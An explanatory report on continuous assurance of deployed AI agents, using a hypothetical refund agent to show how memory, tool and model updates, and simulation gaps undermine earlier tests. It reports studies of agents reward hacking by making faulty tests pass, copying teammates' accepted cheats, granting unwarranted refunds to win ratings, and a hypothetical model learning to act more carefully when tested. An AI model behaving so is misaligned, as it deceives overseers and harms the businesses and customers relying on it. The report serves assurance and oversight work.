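# Assuring AI agents whose actions change during operation

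## What it means to assure an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model repeatedly picks an action, carries it out with a tool and reads the result. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and move money. Assurance means giving justified confidence, through evidence others can check, that a stated claim about a system is true, such as that an agent never makes a payment its owner has ruled out. Agents are difficult to assure because they choose their steps as they go, so their behaviour three months after release may differ from what testers saw.

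### The agent and its loop

Singapore's infocomm regulator, IMDA, notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, but it lists the parts agents usually have. The central part is a model, generally a large language model, which reads text and writes replies. Instructions in ordinary language set the model's role and limits. Tools are programs or services the agent can call to read information or change something, such as a database search or a payment service. Memory stores information for the model to look up later, sometimes across many tasks. Builders usually add a log and controls, which are measures that prevent, detect, limit or reverse unwanted actions. The agent's environment is everything outside it that its actions affect or that gives it information, including data, services, people and other agents.

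The parts work together in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the task, then writes a request to call a tool. Ordinary software makes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model chooses its next action based on that result, and the loop repeats until the model ends the run. The full sequence of actions and results in one run is called a trajectory.

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads orders and customer emails, keeps notes between cases, and issues refunds of up to 200 dollars. It handles 2,000 cases a day with about 15 tool calls each, for a total of about 30,000 calls a day. In one case, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent opens the email, finds the order, checks the price and delivery date, reads the policy on damaged goods, looks through its notes on similar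 cases, refunds 60 dollars, replies to the customer, and saves a new note. Nobody programmed that sequence, and if the order record had shown an earlier refund for the same kettle, the agent should have acted differently from that point on.

Real shops are already close to this. *Kogan taps AI agent to handle customer service* (iTnews) reports that the Australian retailer Kogan first tried a scripted bot, which resolved about six percent of enquiries, and then rebuilt it as an agent that handles ten kinds of customer request. Kogan sees a strong use for the agent in areas including returns and warranty problems.

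According to IMDA, how much an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is its freedom to choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The 200-dollar limit narrows the refund agent's action-space. A detailed written procedure would reduce its autonomy, provided the model followed it.

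### Claims, evidence and the assurance case

*Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, traces the term "assurance" to accountancy. It describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and it distinguishes trust from justified trust. Customers may trust an AI agent that handles refunds because it writes polite emails, but their trust is justified only if it rests on reliable evidence.

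In the current international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), assurance is always about a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false. The refund agent's top claim is that it pays no refund that shop policy forbids. That sentence is incomplete by the standard's definition, because a full claim also covers how long it applies, under what conditions, and how much uncertainty is tolerable. The shop would have to say which kinds of order the claim covers and how sure it needs to be.

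The claim is demanding, because if even one case in a thousand ended in a forbidden refund, the shop would make two such payments a day. It is also narrow. An agent that turned every customer away would satisfy it, so a sensible shop would make other claims as well.

An assurance case is a structured argument linking a claim about a system to its evidence and assumptions. A very small one for the refund agent needs three lines:

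- Claim: the refund agent pays no refund that shop policy forbids.
- Evidence: before release, staff ran the agent on a set of test cases, checked every payment against the policy and found no forbidden refund.
- Assumption: live cases resemble the test cases, and the agent's configuration is still the one the staff tested.

The argument is the reasoning that connects the lines. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe it as a bridge from what one knows or assumes to the claim in question. Here the argument is roughly that an agent that made no forbidden payment on a fair sample of cases will make none on the rest. Writing this down makes its weaknesses easy to find. A finite number of clean test runs cannot establish that the true rate of forbidden refunds is zero, and the whole inference depends on the third line.

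Read strictly, that assumption becomes false as soon as the refund agent saves its first note after release. A configuration is the exact set of model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and settings in use at a given time, and the agent's notes are part of its memory. The shop can't realistically restart its tests after every note, so somebody has to decide which changes matter enough to reopen the case.

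When the claim is about safety, engineers call the document a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had meant following fixed design rules. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. In a safety case, the developer must give a convincing argument to a reader who assumes that the system is unsafe. Critics of this approach say that it can give false assurance because an adequate case is so hard to write or to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

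### One approval or continuous assurance

A safety case usually supports a single decision about whether a system goes ahead. The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. Buhl and colleagues add that in some settings the developer keeps updating the case throughout the system's life.

For aircraft and railways, a single approval can last a long time. As Lee and colleagues explain, engineers build such systems to a precise specification, and the same inputs produce the same outputs. Once tests have confirmed the specification, the justification largely holds until the next redesign or certification cycle. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agents, identifies three assumptions behind a traditional assurance case: the system is fairly stable, the body of evidence is fairly stable, and people manage the change process.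 These assumptions are harder to rely on for agents.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary distinguishes valid arguments from sound ones. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if its premises are also true. Suppose the company that supplies the shop's language model replaces it overnight with a new version, which Lee and colleagues point out can happen outside the owner's control. The reasoning in the shop's assurance case is as good as it was the day before, but one of its premises is now false, so the argument is unsound. The refund agent may be no worse than before, and may even be better, but the shop no longer has grounds for saying so.

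In continuous assurance, people gather and re-examine evidence throughout an agent's operation, not only at release. With a one-time approval, the shop's manager reads the test report, signs it, and looks again when something goes wrong. With continuous assurance, staff also compare live refunds with the policy, record each change of model or instructions, and check whether the old evidence still applies to the current agent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which deals with AI in machines such as cars and robots, proposes assurance cases in which evidence from deployment can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim. In one of its examples, a change in the data a system receives may not make the system unsafe, but may invalidate the measurements used to set an alarm threshold. Similarly, the shop might receive many returns of unwanted gifts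 after Christmas. The agent might handle them without trouble, but tests on ordinary orders would provide little evidence of that.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a case with no such arrangement. The legal department of a large aerospace company had begun to use an agent, built by its own non-engineers, for sensitive work. When someone asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, no one could answer. The paper defines continuous assurance as a recurring process that collects evidence of an agent's readiness, detects failure or decline, and reports the findings to the person responsible. The process checks matters such as whether the agent can still reach its sources and whether its permissions are still active, but it does not attempt to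 prove that the agent's answers are right. A refund agent could pass every check of that kind and still pay a forbidden refund, so the shop's top claim needs evidence about the payments themselves.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard expressly leaves out the vocabulary for assuring a service in ongoing operation. Government guidance from IMDA goes further, recommending tests before deployment, then a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that such monitoring is needed because an agent that retains information between sessions may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. More frequent checks catch failures sooner, as Levy and Berger acknowledge, but they add cost and false alarms, and an informal helper for meeting notes may not warrant as much scrutiny as an agent with access to money.

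### Five mismatches with classical testing

Established methods for testing software do not simply carry over to AI agents. In classical testing, a tester fixes an input, states the expected output, and repeats the test whenever the program changes. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a mapping study that sorts and counts a body of research, describes five mismatches between the assumptions of such testing and the way agents behave. They concern determinacy, decomposition, specification, environment and time.

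Determinacy is the expectation that the same test gives the same result, or a predictably equivalent one. Agents do not meet this expectation because models generate text partly by chance, and because a tool that worked a minute ago may now be down. The refund agent can handle the same claim for a cracked kettle twice and check the policy only one of those times. A tester therefore has to establish a range of acceptable behaviour and can conclude little from one passed run.

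Decomposition assumes that a system will work if its parts work and a limited set of tests shows that they fit together. For the refund agent, the order search, the policy page and the payment service can each work correctly while the agent calls them in the wrong order. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested whether such faults can be detected in a simulated support desk with seven tools. The desk's written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund, but the refund tool pays even if the agent skips the check, as a real payment service would. On a full-price refund, an agent that skips the check pays the right amount and sends the same reply as one that follows the procedure. Mohammadi asked a language model to judge runs from only the customer's request and the final reply. When faults left the reply unchanged, the model flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as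 the matching faultless ones, so its flags did not help distinguish them. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 of those faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. These faults were planted in a simulation, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot, but the result still shows why the trajectory has to be open to inspection, not just the reply.

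Classical tests also need a specification, a statement of correct behaviour precise enough to check. The refund agent's returns policy is written in ordinary prose, which may not settle whether shoes worn once around the house are "unused". Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, took ambiguities like this from Amazon's published return policy and built 40 return requests on them, each with more than one defensible outcome. They paired every request with ten customer personalities and gave the resulting 400 scenarios to four language models. The models disagreed with one another on identical cases, and each was more consistent with itself than with the others, which suggests that each applied its own reading of the rules. A better model might not fix this, since human annotators also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. Until the shop decides what its policy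 means in such cases, the claim that the agent "pays no refund that shop policy forbids" is not yet true or false.

The environment mismatch arises because testers prefer to keep the environment fixed, using sample data and stand-ins for outside services. In operation, the refund agent deals with changing stock records, courier updates and customers who learn from each other which stories get refunds.

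For continuous assurance, the mismatch that matters most is timing. Classical testing tries to establish correctness before release, but by its hundredth day the refund agent may be acting on notes from 200,000 cases that no tester saw. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents misled by their memory, includes a scenario much like the shop's, in which an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and starts giving them to customers who signed for their goods, which the return policy does not allow.

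Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is familiar to engineers. Programs that run many processes at once have long given varying results, and designers of industrial control systems have always had to cope with a changing environment. They regard the combination of three things as new, or newly severe: an open-ended choice of actions, tools whose working contract is partly written in everyday language, and a memory that changes behaviour as it fills. Classical tests are still useful for the parts that behave predictably; the shop can use one to check that its payment service rejects a refund of 201 dollars.

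Mirto and colleagues also sorted 262 papers, published between January 2019 and March 2026, by main subject. They selected the papers from 4,767 database records and a few dozen other candidates. Of these papers, 105 are mainly about behaviour, meaning whether an agent acts competently and consistently over a whole trajectory. Another 61 are mainly about safety, 47 about systems of several agents, and 35 about evidence for regulators. Only 14 are mainly about validity over time, meaning whether a judgment about an agent still holds after the agent or its surroundings have changed.

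The study counts papers and does not grade their quality, so the 105 on behavioural testing do not prove that such testing is mature, and the 14 on time may include excellent work. A single reviewer also chose which papers to include. A second reviewer independently classified the same 262 papers and put only ten under time, so the small figure does not depend on the first reviewer's labels. Seven of the 14 are among the 53 papers that appeared before 2025, and the other seven are among the 209 published since. Research on agents has grown greatly, but very little of that growth has addressed how long a test result stays valid.

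## How an agent's actions change after deployment

An agent can act differently from one week to the next even if its configuration stays the same, because the model picks its words partly by chance or because the environment returns something new. Its actions can also change because its configuration has changed, such as when someone edits the instructions, a supplier replaces the model, or the agent adds notes to its own memory. As long as the refund agent's configuration stays fixed, each new test adds to what the shop learned from earlier ones, but those earlier results may no longer apply after a change.

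| Cause (configuration) | What enters | Possible effect on the refund agent's next action | Can the shop see it? | Earlier evidence it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (fixed) | A chance draw at each word | Skips the policy check in some runs | Only by comparing repeated runs | A single passed test |
| New results from the environment (fixed) | Different data from the same tool call | Refuses a refund because the courier record differs | Yes, if the log keeps tool results | Tests on sample data |
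| Other agents (fixed) | Their messages and finished work | Copies another agent's shortcut | It can see the text, but not its effect | Tests of the agent alone |
| Memory (changed) | Notes on earlier cases | Follows an old case instead of the policy | In principle, but notes arrive at 2,000 a day | Tests with little or no memory |
| Instructions and permissions (changed) | Edited text or wider rights | Applies a new rule, or uses a right it lacked | Yes, for the shop's own edits | Tests under the old wording or limits |
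| Tools (changed) | New defaults, options or descriptions | Sends the same request with a different effect | Often not | Tests of tool calls |
| Supplier's model (changed) | New weights or serving software | Reads the same policy differently | Often not | Every test that used the old model |
| Self-written skills and learning (changed) | New code or altered weights | Reuses a faulty routine | Code yes, weights barely | Tests of the original agent |

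### Chance and new data under a fixed configuration

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every token it could write next, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula, where z is a token's score and T is a setting called temperature:

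P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the refund agent has read a customer's email and can either check the policy, which has a score of 3, or pay at once, which has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it skips the policy check in about 12 percent of runs. At 0.5, it skips the check in about 1.8 percent, or about 36 of 2,000 cases a day. An early difference between runs can also grow, because every later step builds on it.

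A very low temperature setting removes nearly all the deliberate randomness from an agent's output, but the agent still won't be perfectly repeatable. Chauvin and colleagues explain that suppliers process requests from many customers in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly change the model's scores. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. When the researchers repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around their average.

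The agent's environment also introduces differences. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeated, identical calls to tools on 16 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. In every replay from day 22 onward, the same seven tools returned something different from their first answer, although no server's reported version number had changed. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its output should change. The answers from a recommendation tool for Amazon's cloud services grew gradually more different from its first ones, while those from two other tools on the same server stayed the same.

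For the refund agent, the equivalent is an order search that shows "in transit" on Monday and "returned to sender" on Friday. The shop can reconstruct what happened only if its log stores what each tool returned as well as what the agent asked for.

### Other agents in the environment

Agents increasingly share files and messages, so one agent's output becomes part of another's environment. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Vaid preregistered each experiment's design and predictions. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty visible test that any correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task properly. An agent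 counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

Vaid found that 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout.

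Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Fewer agents cheated when a warning came before the record marked the earlier cheat as accepted. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the record had already marked it as accepted.

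The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but about four-fifths of the agents in the study ran on a single OpenAI model. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the figures do not estimate how often deployed agents corrupt each other. They show, however, that testing an agent on its own can miss behaviour that appears when the same agent works with other agents.

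It is less clear how long the influence lasts. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem came with an empty record. The rate was 32 percent among agents whose first problem had also come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Little of the effect passed through the notes here, but Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat stored in shared memory could do lasting harm. If a second agent at the shop marked damage claims "approved, no photo needed" and the refund agent copied that into its notes, an influence from the environment would become part of the configuration.

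### Memory carried between cases

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent's own notes can lead it to act wrongly, even without an attacker. The agent stores past cases that ended in success or good feedback and retrieves them as guides for similar new cases. But good feedback doesn't prove that the action was allowed, since customers tend to like refunds whether or not they were entitled to them.

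In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and save summaries of its strategies to memory. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4 percent of the harmful requests in a set of tests for risky code. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, even though the agent's weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised refusals to only 66.9 percent.

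Another of their experiments closely resembles the case of the refund agent. A simulated customer service agent went through 100 rounds of conversation and stored its experiences, including the customers' ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behavior was steady until round 60 and then abruptly got worse. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Ten requests are a small sample, and the model was not a leading one even in 2025. Still, a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, so a shop that tested its agent once a month could have missed the change for weeks.

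Shao and colleagues also tested seven stronger models on 40 hand-written histories in which a dubious action had earned good feedback. With these histories in memory, leading models including GPT-5 chose actions that worked against the customer or the business in more than 60 percent of cases. Without memory, none did. The researchers wrote the histories to be tempting, so the 60 percent figure measures susceptibility and is a poor guide to how often models would choose such actions in everyday use.

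In live use, it is hard to tell whether memory is making an agent behave worse, because the incoming work changes too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a real mailbox of 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron, covering the months leading up to its collapse. Violations such as leaks of confidential information increased over time, but they also increased for an agent with no memory. The emails were becoming more sensitive, so the increase alone did not show that memory was the cause.

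To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests, without letting the agent store anything about the test. They also ran each request with no memory at all. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent committed it with memory but not without, and if they could trace the offending content to something the agent had retrieved. In simulated medical and university offices, the rate of these violations climbed to roughly 30 to 50 percent for memory designs that searched widely through old material. It stayed flat, often between 10 and 20 percent, for a design that favoured recent material. The 40 requests came from a pool that had caused trouble in a pilot, so rates in an ordinary office would be lower, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. *MemEvoBench*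 also supports the link between memory and unsafe behaviour, since unsafe answers fell substantially when its testers removed the memory.

Stored material can lead an agent to act wrongly even when none of it is false. In one example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an agent read two emails about severance pay, one for 15,000 pounds and one for 25,000, and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised 20,000. A manager reviewing the original emails would have found no reason to delete either of them.

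### Edited instructions, wider permissions and altered tools

Even a true, innocent-looking sentence in an agent's instructions can change what it does. In one of Vaid's comparisons, where agents had no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions explained that code counts as accepted once it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Both versions prohibited cheating. An operator usually knows about its own edits, but the people who tested the agent may not hear of them, and customers don't. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, attributed two to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

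Permissions can also widen without anyone editing them. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines tool updates that keep every old request valid, as developers normally want, but also allow new ones. One server for automating mobile phones added two options for local file paths to 37 of its tools. An agent with permission to use those tools could then make a new kind of request, even though its list of permitted tools hadn't changed. The pilot study found its main class of such changes in 20 of 228 pairs of successive releases, all from six servers, so these changes do happen, but the study doesn't establish how often. If the shop's payment service added an optional field for a different bank account, the agent could send money to the wrong person while staying within the 200-dollar limit.

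The same request can have different effects under different releases of a tool. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two releases of the GitHub MCP server, which lets agents manage code stored on the GitHub website. If an agent asks for a new code repository and gives only a name, version 1.4 creates a private one and version 1.3 creates a public one. If a supplier went back to version 1.3 after a fault, an agent could therefore publish confidential code with a request that had previously been safe. Comparing the tools' descriptions would reveal this difference, but not every such difference. For example, an older release of DBHub, a database tool, changed data even in read-only mode, while a later release rejected the same request. The tool's formal description did not show this difference.

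*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports an August 2026 census of the public MCP registry. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 percent had changed the description, software package or address that they advertise, and 40.6 percent had made changes without changing their identifiers. The addresses of 370 servers had moved to a different host. Many of these changes are probably harmless, since a reworded description counts as a change. But the registry does not record tool definitions, so an operator can't use it to work out which changes matter.

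Agents can become worse at the same tasks when their tools change. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found from real release histories that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6 percent of servers' original tools by the latest version. They then used a language model to make similar changes to the tools on 123 servers, and gave 12 models the same 201 tasks before and after. Task completion scores fell by 13.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding and modifying tools lowered scores substantially, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. A business that reviewed only the tools its agent already used would miss the additions.

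### A model that the supplier changes

The shop rents its model from a supplier and reaches it by name over the internet. The supplier may change which model that name refers to. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Suppliers can also keep the same weights but change other parts of the service, such as safety filters, hidden instructions or the software that decides which model answers a request. All nine suppliers in the study offer dated or numbered versions, and using one avoids the most obvious replacements. However, none of them publishes anything that would let an outsider verify that the model now answering is the one the supplier evaluated.

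Chauvin and colleagues tried to detect such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, which are addresses where suppliers serve a particular model, and asked for one token in return, with its probabilities. They compared each run of 24 answers with the previous 24 and flagged only large differences. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method works only when a supplier discloses probabilities, and it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show that anyone's application became worse. Two of the suppliers the researchers contacted declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

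The shop's records may list the same model, tools and instructions as last month even though one of them has changed. If the agent starts to behave oddly, the shop can't rule out such a change just because its records don't show one.

### Agents that write skills or keep learning

Some agents write small programs while solving a task and keep them as tools for later, often called skills. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, the first harmless and the second involving a security risk. Averaged over eight models, 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool the agent had written was faulty or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify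 patients. Operators can at least read and test such programs.

The order of an agent's steps can also change. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, software spent 20 rounds improving a coding agent's workflow, and the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The selected workflow seemed harmless because it only generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which was sometimes also the most dangerous.

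An agent that keeps training its model while it works is the hardest to assure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that present-day testing relies on developers freezing a model's weights after training, so that the model they evaluate is the same one they release. If the weights keep changing in use, the evaluation describes only an earlier version of the model. Continual testing does not easily fix this, because the model may learn from the tests how to pass them.

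The Initiative illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot. In one scenario, CodeBot becomes better at hacking because it learns from security researchers with honest purposes. In another, it learns that users who object to a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate, so it refuses less and less. In a third, it learns to recognise tests and is more careful when it sees one. In January 2026 the Initiative judged that this kind of learning had yet to arrive at scale in leading models. Shao and colleagues offer some evidence for the general concern. They had two small models train themselves for 200 steps on tasks the models had created, and the models' safety scores fell during training. For a related model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent.

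The Initiative sharply distinguishes learning from memory because an operator can delete a harmful document, but no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. This is a good reason to treat changes to the weights as more serious, but an agent's evaluation can become invalid even when its weights are frozen. The coding agent whose refusals fell to 54.4 percent had frozen weights, and the severance example shows that there may be no single harmful item to delete.

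### One refund case on Monday and on Friday

Suppose the shop's policy requires a photograph before any refund for damage. On Monday, a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked but attaches no photo. The refund agent finds the order, reads the policy, finds nothing relevant in its notes, and asks for a photo. The customer never replies, and the agent issues no refund.

On Wednesday, a different customer complains angrily about a broken teapot, again without a photo. In most runs the agent would have asked for one, but its words are sampled randomly, and this time it refunds 40 dollars without asking. The customer gives five stars. The agent saves a note that a prompt refund for broken kitchenware resolved the complaint and earned a top rating.

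On Friday, a third customer reports a cracked 60-dollar kettle in nearly the same words as Monday's customer. The agent makes the same calls in the same order until it searches its notes. This time the search returns Wednesday's note, and the agent refunds 60 dollars without asking for a picture. Nobody has changed the code, the instructions, the model, the tools or the 200-dollar limit. Wednesday's payment was a chance variation under a fixed configuration, but it became part of the configuration through the note.

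The payment log would show only a modest refund for a plausible complaint. To find the cause, the shop could use the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues and rerun Friday's case in a test copy, several times with the notes and several times without, because the agent might skip the photo by chance in any single run. If the agent asks for a photo only when the notes are missing, memory is the likely cause. If it skips the photo about as often either way, the shop should consider chance, the model or what the tools returned.

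### Variation, adaptation and drift

Variation is the difference between runs under the same configuration. Much of it is harmless, such as two wordings of the same apology, but some is not, as when Wednesday's payment broke a rule. A difference that lasts may be adaptation or drift. Adaptation makes the agent better suited to its conditions and keeps the stated claim true, while drift undermines the claim.

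An observer can't tell adaptation from drift by behaviour alone. Suppose Friday's order record had included a courier's report of a crushed box. Skipping the photo might then have been good judgment, if the policy accepts a courier's report as proof. If the policy requires a photo, the same payment breaches the claim that the agent pays no refund that shop policy forbids, even if it looks sensible. Ratings don't distinguish the two either. The service agent that Shao and colleagues studied was doing better by the measure it had learned from, because its customers were pleased.

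Measuring how far an agent has changed does not help much either. One of the Initiative's suggestions is a drift bound, a limit on how far a deployed model may depart from its evaluated state before it must be evaluated again. This is a reasonable trigger for a closer look, but a large departure may be an improvement, and in Vaid's experiments most agents went from following a rule to breaking it without any change in their weights. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) proposes that the business using a model write "production contracts" that set out how the model may behave, and test each update against them by type of risk. In exploratory trials on several model versions, these targeted tests exposed declines that overall scores had hidden.

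Writing the claim down also lets the shop revise it openly. The shop may find that asking for photographs on small orders costs more in staff time and lost customers than it saves, and drop the rule for orders under 75 dollars. A refund like Friday's would then be within policy, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

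## Why test environments predict live behaviour imperfectly

Even if the shop could keep its refund agent's configuration fixed, the agent might still behave differently in live use than in tests, because the tests use simulated customers and a stand-in payment service.

### A trajectory as a product of choices and responses

Let a_t be the agent's action at step t, and o_t the response that comes back. Let h_t be the history up to that point, meaning the agent's instructions, the customer's first message, and all earlier actions and responses. A trajectory of T steps then has the probability

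P(trajectory) = A(a_1 | h_1) × E(o_1 | h_1, a_1) × … × A(a_T | h_T) × E(o_T | h_T, a_T)

Each A is the chance that the agent picks that action given the history, and each E is the chance that the environment gives that response. For the cracked kettle, the first four factors are the chances that the agent looks up the order, that the search shows a delivered kettle, that the agent then opens the policy, and that the policy page loads.

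A test keeps the agent's factors but replaces the environment's. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that end in a forbidden refund. A test measures that sum with E_test in every product, but the shop wants the sum with E_live. More runs reduce the sampling error, but even unlimited runs would give only the exact failure rate for the test environment.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "sim-to-real gap" from robotics. It defines the gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real environment, and traces it to four sources: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment reacts, and how the tester scores the result.

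### How far the two failure rates can differ

A standard measure of the difference between two environments is total variation distance. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any set of responses. If the distance is 0.5 percent, then "payment declined", or any other kind of response, is at most half a percentage point more likely in one environment than in the other. Suppose the distance is at most e at every step, whatever has happened so far, and that both environments start with the same mix of cases. Then

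|F_test − F_live| ≤ T × e

where F is the failure rate.

Suppose all T responses in a run come from the test environment, and we replace them with live ones one at a time, starting with the first. Each replacement changes nothing before it, and the same rules govern everything after it. It shifts only the probabilities of that one response, which can move the failure rate by at most e. After T replacements, every response is live and the failure rate has moved by at most T times e.

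The refund agent makes about 15 tool calls per case. If e is 0.5 percent, the two failure rates can differ by up to 7.5 percentage points. If a test found forbidden refunds in 0.1 percent of cases, or two a day, the live rate could be as high as 7.6 percent, or 152 a day. To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points, the shop would need an e of about 0.007 percent, or one response in 15,000.

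The 7.5-point gap is a worst case, reached only if almost every differing response decides the outcome and they all shift it in the same direction. A slightly tighter bound is 1 − (1 − e)^T, or about 7.2 points. Most differences would have much less effect, since a courier's status message can be worded in several ways without affecting the refund, and some differences make an agent more careful.

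The shop also can't use the bound to calculate a figure, because nobody knows e. The value of e has to hold for every possible history, and the shop can estimate it only for common ones. The bound does show that a test environment can look almost right at each step and still predict a long case poorly.

### Simulated customers

The customer is probably the hardest part of the refund agent's environment to copy. Testers usually have a language model play the customer, because people are slow and expensive. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of model matters, using the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench. In this popular test, an agent serves a customer under a written policy, and software then checks the shop's database and the agent's answers. The same GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.0 percent of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer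 and in 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by about three points, so the true difference may be smaller.

The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated runs the agent had passed, from none to all five. This selection fixed the simulated average at 50 percent. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, which is close to that average, but within levels the two rates differed by about 15 points on average. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people and never with simulated customers. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with people.

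Some of the gap on the hardest tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five failures in a row on a task may be partly bad luck. Luck doesn't explain the other gap so easily. The simulation error also varied with the customer's dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were off by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A shop therefore can't correct its simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

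*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers supplied all the details at the start and rarely got annoyed. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 percent of its turns were polite and 1.0 percent were short, compared with 15.3 percent and 29.0 percent for people.

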